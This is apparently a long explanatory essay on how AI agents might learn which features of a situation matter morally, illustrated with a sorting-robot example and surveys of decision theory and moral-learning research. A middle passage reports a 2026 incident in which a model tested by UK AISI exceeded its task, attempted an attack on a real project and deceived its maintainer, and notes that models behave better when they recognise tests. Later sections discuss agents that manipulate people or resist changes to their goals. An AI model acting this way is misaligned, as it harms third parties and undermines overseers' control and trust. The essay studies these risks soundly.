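So a robot that knew which three of its six features mattered could ask about half as often. A robot that compared situations using 29 readings, as many as Pierce and Kuipers's robot has, would hardly become independent.

The distance also has to reflect the features that matter. If it ignores the hatch, a jammed hatch looks familiar and the robot pushes. If it gives the radio a lot of weight, the robot asks for help whenever the music starts. Plaut and colleagues note that if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would have to count as dissimilar. Their proof assumes that the agent measures such distances perfectly, but reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is an open problem. They would like agents to learn caution without a mentor, from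 bad but survivable experiences, as people become careful about food after food poisoning.

### Deciding from remembered cases

All these agents compare policies using a model of the world, a set of hypotheses or a mentor. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a theory in 1995, case-based decision theory, in which the agent needs only its memory. It doesn't have to list the possible outcomes of an action or give them probabilities. Each remembered case consists of a problem q, the act a that someone chose, and the result r. In a new problem p, the score of an act is:

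U(a) = Σ s(p, q) u(r)

The sum runs over the remembered cases in which someone chose a. s(p, q) measures how similar the old problem is to the new one, and u(r) is the value of the result compared with a level the agent considers satisfactory. The agent chooses the act with the highest score.

Suppose the robot is holding a crate, the hatch is jammed and the radio is playing. It remembers three cases. To measure similarity, it adds up the weights of the features that differ and takes exp(−total). The last two columns show the result when one feature has a weight of 2 and the other has none:

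| Act | Hatch | Radio | Value of the result | Similarity if only the hatch counts | Similarity if only the radio counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| push | clear | playing | 1 | 0.14 | 1 |
| push | jammed | silent | −1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| wait | jammed | silent | 0.2 | 1 | 0.14 |

If only the hatch counts, pushing scores 0.14 − 1 = −0.86 and waiting scores 0.2, so the robot waits. If only the radio counts, pushing scores 0.86 and waiting scores 0.03, so it pushes and drops the crate. The memory is the same in both cases, so the choice changes only because of the weights, which encode which features matter. A state abstraction is an extreme version of this, with a similarity of 1 between situations in the same group and 0 between situations in different groups.

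The robot can estimate the weights from its records. In 2006, Gilboa, Offer Lieberman and Schmeidler described a statistical method that predicts each result as a similarity-weighted average of earlier ones and picks the weights that fit best. For a simplified version, suppose the robot has pushed once in each of the four combinations of hatch and radio, with a result of 1 when the hatch was clear and −1 when it was jammed. It predicts each result from the other three. When the true result is 1, the prediction is 0.57 if only the hatch counts and −0.79 if only the radio does, so the data favour the hatch.

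These estimates have the same limits as other learning from results. They can't show how to divide the weight between the lamp and the crate, and they assign no weight to the animal. The robot also had to drop two crates to learn about the hatch. It can't learn about a fatal command from its own experience, though its memory can include cases it has only heard about.

An untried act scores zero, so the agent keeps to a familiar act as long as its results are better than satisfactory, and tries something new when every familiar act scores below zero. If the robot would be satisfied with 80 deliveries, it will never try commands 5 and 6. If it wants 150, it will try one of them. In 1996 Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that an agent facing the same problem repeatedly can find the best act by adjusting the level of results it finds satisfactory in the right way, but it has to try every act many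 times. The theory doesn't specify the right level when a trial could be fatal.

### Outcomes that nobody imagined

An agent that does use probabilities needs a way to revise them when it discovers an outcome that wasn't on its list. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013. They define a state as an assignment of one outcome to each act. With two unknown commands and two possible outcomes, repair and burn-out, there are 2² = 4 states. If the robot learns that a command might also set off the sprinklers, there are 3² = 9. If it instead discovers a third command, there are 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two.

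Their rule is that the relative probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same:

P′(E) / P′(F) = P(E) / P(F)

P is the agent's belief before the discovery, P′ is its belief afterwards, and E and F are events it already had in mind. Suppose the robot gave 60% to "5 repairs and 6 burns out" and 40% to the reverse. If it now gives 10% to the states with sprinklers, the other two fall to 54% and 36%, still a ratio of 3 to 2. Karni and Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism, because ordinary Bayesian learning preserves these ratios when it removes possibilities rather than adds them.

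The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have objected that a new possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones. If the cable for command 6 runs along the sprinkler pipe, learning about the sprinklers might give the robot reason to think command 6 is more likely to burn out its motor. The ratio of 3 to 2 should then change. So the rule seems reasonable only when the discovery isn't evidence about the earlier possibilities, and the agent has to judge whether it is. The rule also doesn't determine the 10%.

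In 2017 Karni and Vierø extended the theory to agents who suspect that there are outcomes they can't yet describe. Such an agent gives some probability to an unknown outcome and some value to encountering one. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that command 5 repairs the hatch, and reserves 10% for something it hasn't thought of, which it values at v deliveries. Pressing 5 is then better than leaving it alone if 0.9 × 200 + 0.1v is more than 100, so v must be above −800. Karni and Vierø derive the probability and the value from choices the agent already makes, so a new agent can't get them from the theory. An engineer who thinks that command 5 might injure someone would set v far below −800, and the robot would leave the command alone.

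## Can an agent learn from people which features matter morally?

An engineer who stops the robot from pressing command 5 because it might injure someone applies a standard that the robot's reward leaves out. The robot also needs such a standard to recognize that the live animal in the crate matters, since the animal doesn't affect the reward either. The robot might learn one from people's moral judgments, or from how they treat each other.

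### The two parts of a moral theory

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, split a moral theory into two parts. One part specifies which properties of the options matter in each context. The other ranks sets of these properties. If N(x, K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has in context K, an available option x is permissible when:

N(x, K) ranks at least as high as N(y, K), for every available option y

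Suppose the hatch leads to a furnace that burns waste. The robot is holding a crate, and it can push the crate through or set it aside. A simple theory might count two properties and rank their combinations as follows:

{delivers a crate} > { } > {delivers a crate, kills an animal}

If the crate contains only waste, pushing has the first set of properties and setting the crate aside has none, so the robot should push. If it contains an animal, pushing has the last set, so the robot should set the crate aside.

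An agent can get either part wrong. If "kills an animal" isn't on its list of relevant properties, it treats the two crates the same and pushes both. If the property is on the list but the agent ranks the last set above the empty one, it takes the animal into account and pushes the crate anyway.

Some relevant properties of an option depend on what else is available. Dietrich and List borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite dinner guest never takes the biggest piece of cake. The guest may take the medium piece when the plate holds a big, a medium and a small one, but not once the big piece is gone. No single ranking of the pieces fits both cases, because the medium and small pieces would have to rank equally in the first and the small one higher in the second. The relevant property is whether a piece is the biggest on offer. To a robot that recorded only the size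 of the piece, the same choice would appear acceptable in one case and rude in the other.

People's verdicts also don't determine which properties matter. A second theory might ignore killing and count whether an action breaks a house rule, where the house rules forbid burning animals. Both theories permit the same actions until someone repeals the rule. Dietrich and List compare this to rival scientific theories that explain the same observations. A robot that learned only from verdicts could learn either theory, just as a robot that learns from behaviour can learn the wrong reward.

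### Learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that builds a moral principle from cases that ethicists have judged. The program uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that accepts all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones.

One set of cases concerns a car that can take over from its driver. In case 1, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist thinks the car should leave the driver in control. In case 2, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist thinks the car should take over. The ethicist scores each action on the relevant features:

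| | Preventing a collision | Staying in lane | Respecting the driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, take over | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Case 1, leave the driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Case 2, take over | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Case 2, leave the driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The program then works as follows:

1. It subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's. Case 1 gives (0, 0, 2), which the principle must accept. The reverse, (0, 0, −2), is a preference for the worse action, which the principle must reject.
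2. It starts with a principle that accepts everything and raises the minimum values until the principle rejects the reverse. Here it is enough to require a difference in autonomy of at least −1.
3. Case 2 gives (0, 2, −2). The principle wrongly rejects this, and wrongly accepts its reverse.
4. The program therefore tightens the first clause and adds a second. One action is now preferable to another if its differences in lane-keeping and autonomy are both at least −1, or if its difference in lane-keeping is at least 1.

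Further cases add features such as the speed limit and harm to people. Even after several cases, the principle can still have dangerous gaps. In Anderson and Anderson's sixth case, someone is standing in front of the car and the driver hasn't begun to brake. The principle from the first four cases would leave the driver in control. That choice scores 2 worse on preventing harm to people, but the principle allows a difference of up to 3 if the car respects the driver's autonomy. The program can't correct this until the ethicist supplies the pedestrian case.

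The ethicist also supplies the features. The program infers whether to maximise or minimise each one, and it detects when a feature must be missing. Suppose an ethicist approves of pushing one crate and disapproves of pushing another, but has described both only as "delivered on time". The program flags the contradiction, and the ethicist can resolve it by adding the feature "kills an animal". Nothing prompts the ethicist to add that feature unless such a pair of cases comes up.

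Ethicists agreed with the system's judgment on 123 of 140 test questions. Anderson and Anderson think ethicists agree about many of the situations machines will face, and that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists disagree.

### Learning whose interests count

Children rarely get their morality as a list of scored features. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model a learner who sees a limited number of other people's choices and works out how much weight they give to different people's welfare. In the model, someone's utility is:

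U = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × Σ αⱼ × (welfare of person j)

αⱼ = φⱼ + Σ wₚ fₚ(j)

Here γ measures how much the person cares about others, and αⱼ is the weight on person j. Each fₚ is 1 if j has a certain relationship to the person, such as being a relative, and 0 otherwise. The weights wₚ are the person's moral theory, and φⱼ covers any special feeling towards j.

Suppose the robot watches an operator who can give a benefit of 3 to a brother or a benefit of 5 to a stranger. The robot considers two theories equally likely. Under the first, the operator gives everyone a weight of 0.2 and relatives an extra 0.5. Under the second, the operator gives everyone a weight of 0.7. The brother's benefit is then worth 2.1 under both theories, while the stranger's is worth 1 under the first and 3.5 under the second. In the model, people usually but not always pick the better option, with probabilities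 given by the same kind of formula as in reward learning. With γ and the consistency of choice both set to 1, the operator helps the brother 75% of the time under the first theory and 20% under the second. Seeing the operator help the brother once makes the robot 79% sure of the first theory, and seeing it twice makes it 93% sure. The robot can then predict how the operator would treat a cousin it has never seen.

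The learner needs few observations of each person because it also assumes that members of a group have similar weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 people in two groups, with a learner that mostly saw relatives and members of its own group. It soon inferred their weights but remained uncertain about the other group's.

Inferring someone's values is different from adopting them. In the model, learners move their own weights towards those of the people they value. They also adjust their weights to fit their feelings about individuals. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of Huckleberry Finn, who grows attached to Jim, a man escaping slavery, and comes to give more weight to other Black people too.

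The same mechanism could in principle extend to animals. Suppose a learner gives no weight to animals, then forms an attachment of strength 1 to one of the ten animals it knows. The single weight w for all ten that best fits these feelings minimizes (1 − w)² + 9w², which gives w = 0.1, so caring about one animal gives the other nine some weight too. But this works only because the example includes "is an animal" as a relationship. The six relationships in the published model are self, relatives, in-group, all people, and two kinds of reciprocity. The learner mainly has to find their weights, though Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that people could also learn which relationships count.

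The results come from simulations, so they show that this kind of learning could work, but not that children learn this way. The model also has no built-in tendency towards better values. In the simulations, hatred of one individual narrowed a learner's concern for others, and the researchers note that a demagogue can do the same to a whole group of followers.

### Moral judgments in reinforcement learning

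An agent that learns from reward can use people's moral judgments as a correction. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with moral labels on what the player can do. Their agent used a language model trained on people's judgments of everyday actions. If the model scored an action as wrong above some threshold, the agent subtracted a large penalty from the action's estimated value:

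Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − penalty

With a penalty of 10, the sorting robot's reward for pushing an animal into the furnace would be 1 − 10 = −9, so it would set the crate aside. Hendrycks and colleagues found that their agents behaved better without doing worse at the games. The method depends on the language model detecting the animal in the description of the scene.

In 2024, Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi instead put moral standards into the reward. They trained a language model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. One reward penalised the model for betraying a partner who had just cooperated. Another gave it the two players' combined points. This training could undo a selfish strategy the model had learned earlier, and some of the new behaviour carried over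 to similar games. But the researchers chose the morally relevant features, such as whether the partner had just cooperated, before training began.

### Does the animal always count the same way?

Particularists in moral philosophy doubt that features have fixed moral weights. Jonathan Dancy, whom Dietrich and List quote, argues that a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. For example, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it in protest if the law interferes in private life where it shouldn't.

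The sorting room could work like this too. Suppose the hatch leads to the furnace on some days and to a vet on others. Waste belongs in the furnace, and animals belong with the vet:

| | Hatch leads to the furnace | Hatch leads to the vet |
|---|---|---|
| Crate of waste | push | don't push |
| Crate with an animal | don't push | push |

No theory that gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the weights can produce these verdicts. Suppose pushing a crate of waste on a furnace day scores *b*, and the score changes by *a* if there is an animal and by *v* if the hatch leads to the vet. The two "push" cases score *b* and *b* + *a* + *v*. Both scores must be positive, so their sum, 2*b* + *a* + *v*, must be positive. The two "don't push" cases score *b* + *a* and *b* + *v*. Both scores must be negative, but they have the same sum, which would then have to be both positive and negative.

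Dietrich and List call a theory atomistic if adding the same further properties to two sets of properties never changes which set ranks higher, and holistic otherwise. They show that redefining the properties can always turn a holistic theory into an atomistic one. Here, "harms an animal" and "helps an animal" could replace "has an animal in it", with a similar change for the waste. GenEth would need the ethicist to do this, because it treats each feature as something always to maximise or always to minimise. In the worst case, though, each new property describes just one option in one exact situation, so the theory only lists the verdicts again.

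So holism alone doesn't prevent learning. The verdicts in the table follow the same pattern as the two wall switches, and a robot that considers features together can learn it. Particularism is a greater threat if it means that right actions have no pattern in their non-moral features. With six yes-or-no features, there would be 64 unrelated verdicts, and a robot that had learned 63 of them would have no basis for predicting the last.

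In 2000 Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that right actions must have something in common. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples, then apply it to new cases in ways that others can understand and often agree with. If the examples had nothing in common, a learner would have nothing to pick up. A particularist can answer that the examples do have something in common, but that only someone who already shares the moral outlook can see it.

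Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem to be right that a learnable concept needs some pattern, but the pattern might be too complicated for anyone to write down. That would be a serious problem for a program like GenEth, which produces an explicit principle. It would matter less for a language model, which can learn to tell good prose from bad without a list of rules. Such a model is also trained on far more moral judgments than any ethicist could enter by hand.

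### Picking out what matters in a story

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how well language models find the morally relevant features of a situation. They point out that most tests already pick out many of these features for the model. A test story leaves out details such as the weather and the furniture, so almost everything in it is relevant. It also uses words such as "steal" and "lie", and ends with a question about what to do.

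The first experiment used 12 stories from earlier studies. Six models and 22 members of the public listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion, and identified what further information would be useful. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers without needing to agree with the conclusions.

The second experiment used 12 new stories from an unpublished collection. The researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, and the relevant features now appeared among irrelevant details. They added answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people compared the results. Kilov and colleagues report scores from a Bradley–Terry model, which convert into how often people would prefer a model's list of features to the public's:

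| | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |

None of the models did significantly worse than the public on the published stories, but three of the six did on the new ones. The models' explanations and conclusions were still about as good as people's, so they were weaker mainly at finding and weighting the features. The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five questions.

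This is moderate evidence that irrelevant details make moral features harder for models to find. The new stories contained more irrelevant details, but they also lacked moral vocabulary and couldn't have been in the models' training data. The human answers were also better than typical, because the researchers picked the best of several for each story. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may have reacted to differences in style, and that 12 stories about personal dilemmas cover only a small part of morality. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages don't describe current models.

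Few other studies have tested this ability. *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 conference survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. In all but one, models had to give verdicts. Researchers examined whether models could weigh the relevant features in 23 of the papers, sometimes only indirectly, and whether models could identify when they needed more information in three. By the survey's count, only the Jiminy Cricket study required models to extract the moral details from a raw stream of information.

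A model might also give a good answer by imitation. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a model reproduces the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. One way to check for this is to change one detail at a time. A model that objects to burning a crate with an animal in it should still object when the radio is off, but not when the animal is a toy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Haas and colleagues' plan for testing moral competence covers irrelevant considerations as well as relevant ones.

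### Recognising a feature and acting on it

An agent that passes every such test may still act badly. The sorting robot could correctly label each crate that contains an animal and then push it into the furnace, because it would still get a reward of 1 for the delivery. Snoswell and colleagues say that language models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour.

An incident in July 2026 gave researchers a chance to study this gap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model had internet access and that its usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people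 and organisations. The worst case, according to AISI (2026), was an attempted attack on a real software project, in which the model also tried to deceive the project's maintainer. The attempt caused no harm.

AISI then replayed the scenario in simulation. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower its attack rate. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

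The result has at least three possible explanations. The model may have treated harm to the target as relevant but given it too little weight against finishing the task. It may consider harm only when someone asks about it. Or it may not have believed that the target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Because the model was told about the real person, the result counts against simple ignorance. It doesn't rule out disbelief, since the model could have taken the statement as part of the test.

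It is also hard to tell whether the problem is shrinking. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but their outputs more often described the situation as a test, and models may behave better in situations they identify as tests. But Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

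If a model judges better than it acts, developers might use its judgments to restrain it. Before each risky step, a separate copy could judge whether the step would harm anyone, and a program could block the step if so. This resembles the penalty in the text adventures. It might have stopped the attacks that Mythos 5, when asked, described as harmful. It would be less reliable where the copy also concluded, on invalid grounds, that the target was simulated. Someone would then have to check independently whether the target was real.

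## Could an agent work out for itself what matters?

An agent that learns right and wrong from people also learns their mistakes. One trained on the moral judgments of people in 1500 might well have approved of burning witches. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think that, given humanity's moral record, an AI built to serve human preferences might be as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one.

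In *Free agents* (2023), Campolo proposes that an agent work out what matters by its own reasoning. The designer gives it a starting evaluation that ranks situations as better or worse. This evaluation guides the agent's actions, but the agent may later revise it. Only the agent's thinking has to be free, so a designer could still restrict it to answering "yes" or "no".

### A graph, a set of values and a workspace

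The agent's world model is a graph. Each point is a state of the world, and each arrow is labelled with an action that leads from one state to another. The agent adds points and arrows as it acts. The evaluation gives every point a number, and over time the agent tends to move towards points with higher numbers.

The agent also has a workspace and mental actions that change what is in it. A mental action might copy part of the present state into the workspace, reset it to zero or add 1 to it. Together, such simple actions can compute anything a computer can, given enough time and memory. At first the agent doesn't know what its mental actions do, and it finds out by using them. It therefore has to solve the sorting robot's problem for its thinking as well as its arm. In a world so simple that thinking never helped, the agent wouldn't learn to reason and would keep its starting evaluation.

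In the version of the sorting room where the hatch leads to a furnace, a revision might look like this:

| Where the robot ends up | Starting evaluation | After a revision |
|---|---|---|
| a crate of waste has burnt | 1 | 1 |
| a crate with an animal in it has burnt | 1 | −5 |
| the crate is set aside | 0 | 0 |

The robot used to push every crate, and now it sets the animals aside. But the model doesn't explain why the new number is −5. A workspace that can compute anything could also compute 1 or 20. Campolo fills this gap by assuming that the agent will form beliefs about value and that such beliefs, by definition, make it revise the evaluation to match. In a note added in 2025, he says he is a bit dissatisfied with the model because it leaves many details open.

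### The robot that valued yellow

*Free agents* uses a story about a robot to show how beliefs about value could come to control action. The robot's programmers give it rules for acting. For fun, they also give it a rule for forming beliefs: once it has seen yellow, it will believe that yellow is the most important colour. This belief has no effect on its actions until a monitor compares the two:

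1. The robot follows its action rules and puts on red shoes.
2. The monitor detects the conflict with the belief about yellow, and stores "yellow shoes" as the response to this situation.
3. When the situation comes up again, the stored response overrides the action rule.
4. The monitor then rewrites the rule, so that yellow shoes become the default.

Every step is automatic. To turn this robot into a free agent, Campolo would replace the rule about yellow with reasoning that the agent has learnt. But the monitor would work equally well with any belief, including a belief that cruelty is good. The monitor explains how an agent could come to act on its values, but the agent would still have to reach the right values through its reasoning.

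*Free agents* also sketches a version for language models. Someone tells a model how its makers trained it, asks what training objective would make its answers more moral, and trains a new model on the objective it proposes. The person supplies the aim of being more moral, and the model works out only what that involves.

### From feeling to importance

Campolo's April 2026 essay tries to show where the right values could come from. It builds up from statements that are hard to deny, with the help of an imaginary device that lets one conscious being briefly experience what another experiences. The right-hand column lists what each statement needs in order to hold:

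| Statement | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Some experiences look darker than others. | an observer who can see the difference, or can borrow the sight of someone who does |
| Some experiences feel better than others. | a being that feels good and bad, or access to one |
| Some of these feelings affect action more than other experiences do. | an agent whose feelings move it |
| Some things seem more important than others, and this affects action. | a detailed enough model of the world, and reasoning that can change any action |
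| With enough knowledge and time, the agent acts to reduce suffering and improve wellbeing. | a reason to count other beings' feelings, and no equally convincing case for the opposite |

The first two statements are safe for people. Someone who saw everything as equally bright would accept the first after using the device, and someone who had never felt good or bad would accept the second.

They are less safe for machines. Campolo suggests that an unconscious AI could build a conscious, trustworthy one and ask it how things feel, but the builder would have trouble telling whether it had succeeded. *The talker feeler gap* argues that nothing in training requires success to feel good to a system. If the system has feelings at all, they could match the training objective, oppose it or be unrelated to it. Behaviour may not settle the question either. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI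 Wellbeing*, language models try to end bad experiences when they can and behave robustly as though they had wellbeing, but are not necessarily conscious.

A monk who feels what everyone else feels but never flinches is a possible counterexample to the third statement. The device can't be used to refute this, because the monk's experiences would be the same as other people's. Campolo replies that the monk's pain may feel different after all, or that the monk may hold still because he thinks it is important to do so. Campolo then limits the claim to agents unlike the monk.

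The fourth covers people who give to charity because helping seems worth doing, whether or not it feels good. Campolo excludes agents that can reason only about how to reach a fixed goal, and agents that recognise something as important but never act on it.

The biggest step is from "this feels bad to me" to "this is worth preventing, whoever feels it". With the device, the sorting robot could learn exactly how burning feels to the animal. It might treat this as a reason to set the crate aside, or only as another fact about animals, like their weight. Campolo points out that an agent that plans for its own future already acts for someone remote from its present self, so the idea of acting for others can't be completely alien to it. But the agent could understand that idea without adopting it.

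### A bet against nihilism

The essay addresses the last statement with a wager. While using the device, the agent meets some philosophers who think that suffering and wellbeing matter and others who think that nothing does. It can't refute either group. If it acts on the first view and the second is right, it loses nothing important, so it should act on the first.

The wager can be put in numbers. Suppose that pressing a button would spare others 10 units of suffering. Let p be the agent's probability that suffering is bad, and q its probability that spreading suffering is what matters. The expected importance of pressing is then:

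10p − 10q

A robot that was 98% sure that nothing matters and gave the other 2% to the view that suffering is bad should still press, because the probability of nihilism doesn't enter the calculation. If it split the 2% evenly between that view and the view that suffering is good, the two would cancel out and the wager would fail. Campolo accepts this, but answers that nobody has made a comparably good case for spreading suffering.

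Egoism is a more serious rival. If pressing also lowers the agent's own wellbeing by 1 unit, it is a net gain of 9 on the first view and a loss of 1 on the egoist's. Leaving nihilism aside, the agent should press if it gives the first view a probability above 10%. This assumes that importance can be measured in the same units on both views, which neither view establishes.

A sorting robot might also consider the view that machines should do what their owners ask. Many people would find that much more plausible than the view that suffering is good, and it could require the robot to burn the crate. Campolo mentions obedience as a possible outcome and finds it less convincing, but the wager doesn't rule it out.

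The wager also has to motivate the agent. The philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill, who has made a similar argument, conjectures that every biological agent able to represent value will be motivated to choose an option that might have value over one that can't. Whether this holds for a machine depends on its design.

### Coming to endorse one's own reasoning

A companion post discusses how an agent that begins with only desires could come to care which of them it acts on. It starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 use of the word "wanton" for a being that acts on its desires without caring which of them moves it. Frankfurt counted young children and all nonhuman animals that have desires as wantons.

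In Campolo's model, several forces push a wanton towards its possible actions, and it takes the action with the highest total. One of the forces is what seems worth doing, which reasoning can change. For a sorting robot that holds a crate with an animal in it, the forces might be:

| Force | Push the crate | Set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| habit | 2 | 0 |
| pull of reward | 3 | 1 |
| what seems worth doing | 0 | 6 |
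| total | 5 | 7 |

The robot sets the crate aside. Without the third force, reasoning, it would push instead, by 5 to 1. Removing either of the other two forces would not change what it does, so reasoning is the main cause of its action in this situation.

An agent that reasons about many subjects will at some point reason about itself. It may ask whether it could be wrong about what is worth doing, and whether it should act on habit instead. It answers with rules of thumb it learnt elsewhere. If it has found that checking the hatch works better than guessing, it may conclude that a reliable way of working out what to do is better than an unreliable one. Acting on habit then looks like trusting a faulty sensor. The agent comes to prefer being moved by its reasoning, and so it is no longer a wanton.

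In Campolo's second route, an agent that suspects extreme suffering is bad in itself has a reason to find out reliably what else is good or bad in itself. He expects the agent to consider the alternatives to his two routes less sensible, but he doesn't claim to prove that it will take either one.

The post assumes that agents of this kind will agree about suffering and wellbeing, so it can't be used as evidence that they will. The route through reliability would also work for the robot that valued yellow. If it concluded through its reasoning that yellow mattered most, it could come to endorse that reasoning just as firmly.

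### What language models say when asked

Campolo asked five AI systems, including Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Olmo 3, whether anything matters, in 20 to 30 exchanges in August, September and December 2025. When he asked them to reason impartially, they tended to say that some things do matter and to name suffering, wellbeing and consciousness. They did so even after arguing for nihilism and for the opposite view and then comparing the two, and the order of the arguments didn't seem to explain the result. But when he asked only "Does anything matter?", they tended to give nihilistic or existentialist answers.

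Campolo doubts that post-training, an obvious explanation, is the main cause of the models' answers. Companies train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which could make them more likely to say that suffering matters than that nothing does. But the models wrote long arguments for nihilism when he asked, and he expects that the word "consciousness" rarely appears in such training. A version of Mistral that will explain how to build a bomb also gave answers similar to those of the other models.

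These replies are fairly weak. Training that removes a model's refusals doesn't necessarily remove its opinions. Post-training can also change what a model says on subjects the training examples never mention. *Consciousness Cluster* reports that GPT-4.1, after being trained to say it was conscious, acquired new preferences that weren't in the training data.

The wording of the prompts may also have influenced the answers. Several told the model to be a rational, unbiased philosopher or observer and to reach a conclusion about how to act. In the example that Campolo considers most important, Gemini wrote the prompt itself. That prompt listed minimising suffering as a sample conclusion, alongside preserving complexity, maximising freedom and "Nothing", and expressly allowed an argument like Pascal's wager. If a model names suffering after reading that, its answer is weak evidence that it worked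 out for itself what matters. Some shorter prompts led to similar answers, but they still asked the model to take the view of an observer of the universe.

The models' answers may also have come from their training text. *Taking the Training Wheels Off* argues that nearly all current alignment methods assume the model already contains good characters, which it can imitate because its training text describes people like them. A request for an impartial philosopher may simply lead the model to imitate one of these characters. Campolo objects that an average of all moral philosophy would give more space to Aristotle and Kant than the models did. But the prompts asked for impartial reasoning from first principles rather than an average, and much of the writing that fits this description may well be about suffering and wellbeing.

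Campolo thinks the models most likely reasoned about how the world works and concluded that suffering matters. Their answers could also come from repeating the training text. As with the lamp and the crate, the observations so far fit both explanations, so someone has to test which is right.

### A controlled test

*Independent alignment of language models* describes how such an experiment might begin. Researchers would train a model on text without moral philosophy or politics, then teach it to reason using problems from science and everyday life. After that, they would ask it what matters and how it would like to change itself. Campolo has so far tried the questioning on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had already had moral training. The model concluded that facts about what is good or bad for conscious beings are real.

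Researchers could train several otherwise identical models, each on a version of the training text in which people value something different, such as wellbeing, honour or the colour yellow. This would be more informative than just leaving out moral philosophy, which wouldn't be enough because novels, news reports and medical advice also present pain as bad. If every model came to favour whatever people valued in its own text, its reasoning would have added little. If they all settled on suffering and wellbeing, that would strongly support Campolo's explanation. Using small models would make the experiment affordable, but they might reason too poorly for the result to mean much.

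The researchers should also compare answers with and without extended reasoning, and have the prompts written by people who don't know which answer anyone expects. The prompts shouldn't contain sample conclusions, and whoever classifies the answers shouldn't know which model gave them.

They would also need far more answers. Twenty to thirty exchanges with five systems come to about five each. If a model gives the same answer in five independent tries, it could still give a different one up to 45% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 identical answers, that limit falls to 1%. The test should cover the models' actions as well as their answers, because Mythos 5 attacked targets that it said an attack would harm.

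### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which says that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. If the thesis is right, a sorting robot could read every book on ethics and use what it learnt only to predict when an inspector would stop it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on *Free agents*, recalls stories of people who tried to teach sociopaths to care about others. In these stories, the sociopaths learnt to understand other people's values and used that knowledge to manipulate them better.

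Campolo doesn't reject Bostrom's thesis that someone could build an intelligent agent with a terrible goal. He claims that agents of a particular design would end up with good goals, which is compatible with the thesis. Bostrom allowed that there might be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, and thought that his thesis could still be true. The thesis does mean, though, that making an agent more intelligent isn't enough to give it good goals.

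The proposal depends heavily on the condition that the agent's reasoning can change any of its actions. A critic of one of Campolo's 2025 posts described a machine that calculates which outputs will produce the most stamps and then sends them. Campolo replied that this wasn't the kind of agent he meant. That is reasonable, but a defender could explain away any intelligent agent that stayed cruel by saying that something must have restricted its reasoning. To make the prediction testable, someone would have to say in advance which systems qualify, perhaps by checking whether reasoning changes their goals in matters unrelated to morality.

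An agent might also resist changes to its goals. Bostrom argued that agents usually have a reason to protect their present goals, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. A robot that still prefers deliveries could block the change that would make it spare animals. Campolo expects the opposite, because if the robot acts on its judgment even occasionally, it can use one of those occasions to make itself do so more often. Both could happen in the same agent, and the outcome may depend on which comes first.

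### Does the starting point decide the result?

Byrnes considers the starting evaluation "extremely central". To see why, suppose that two robots know the same facts and revise their evaluations in the same way, by treating similar things alike. Each decides that damage to itself and injury to an animal are similar, so it averages their values. If the first robot starts with −4 for damage to itself and 0 for injury to the animal, it ends with −2 for both and begins to care about the animal. If the second starts with 0 for both, they stay at 0.

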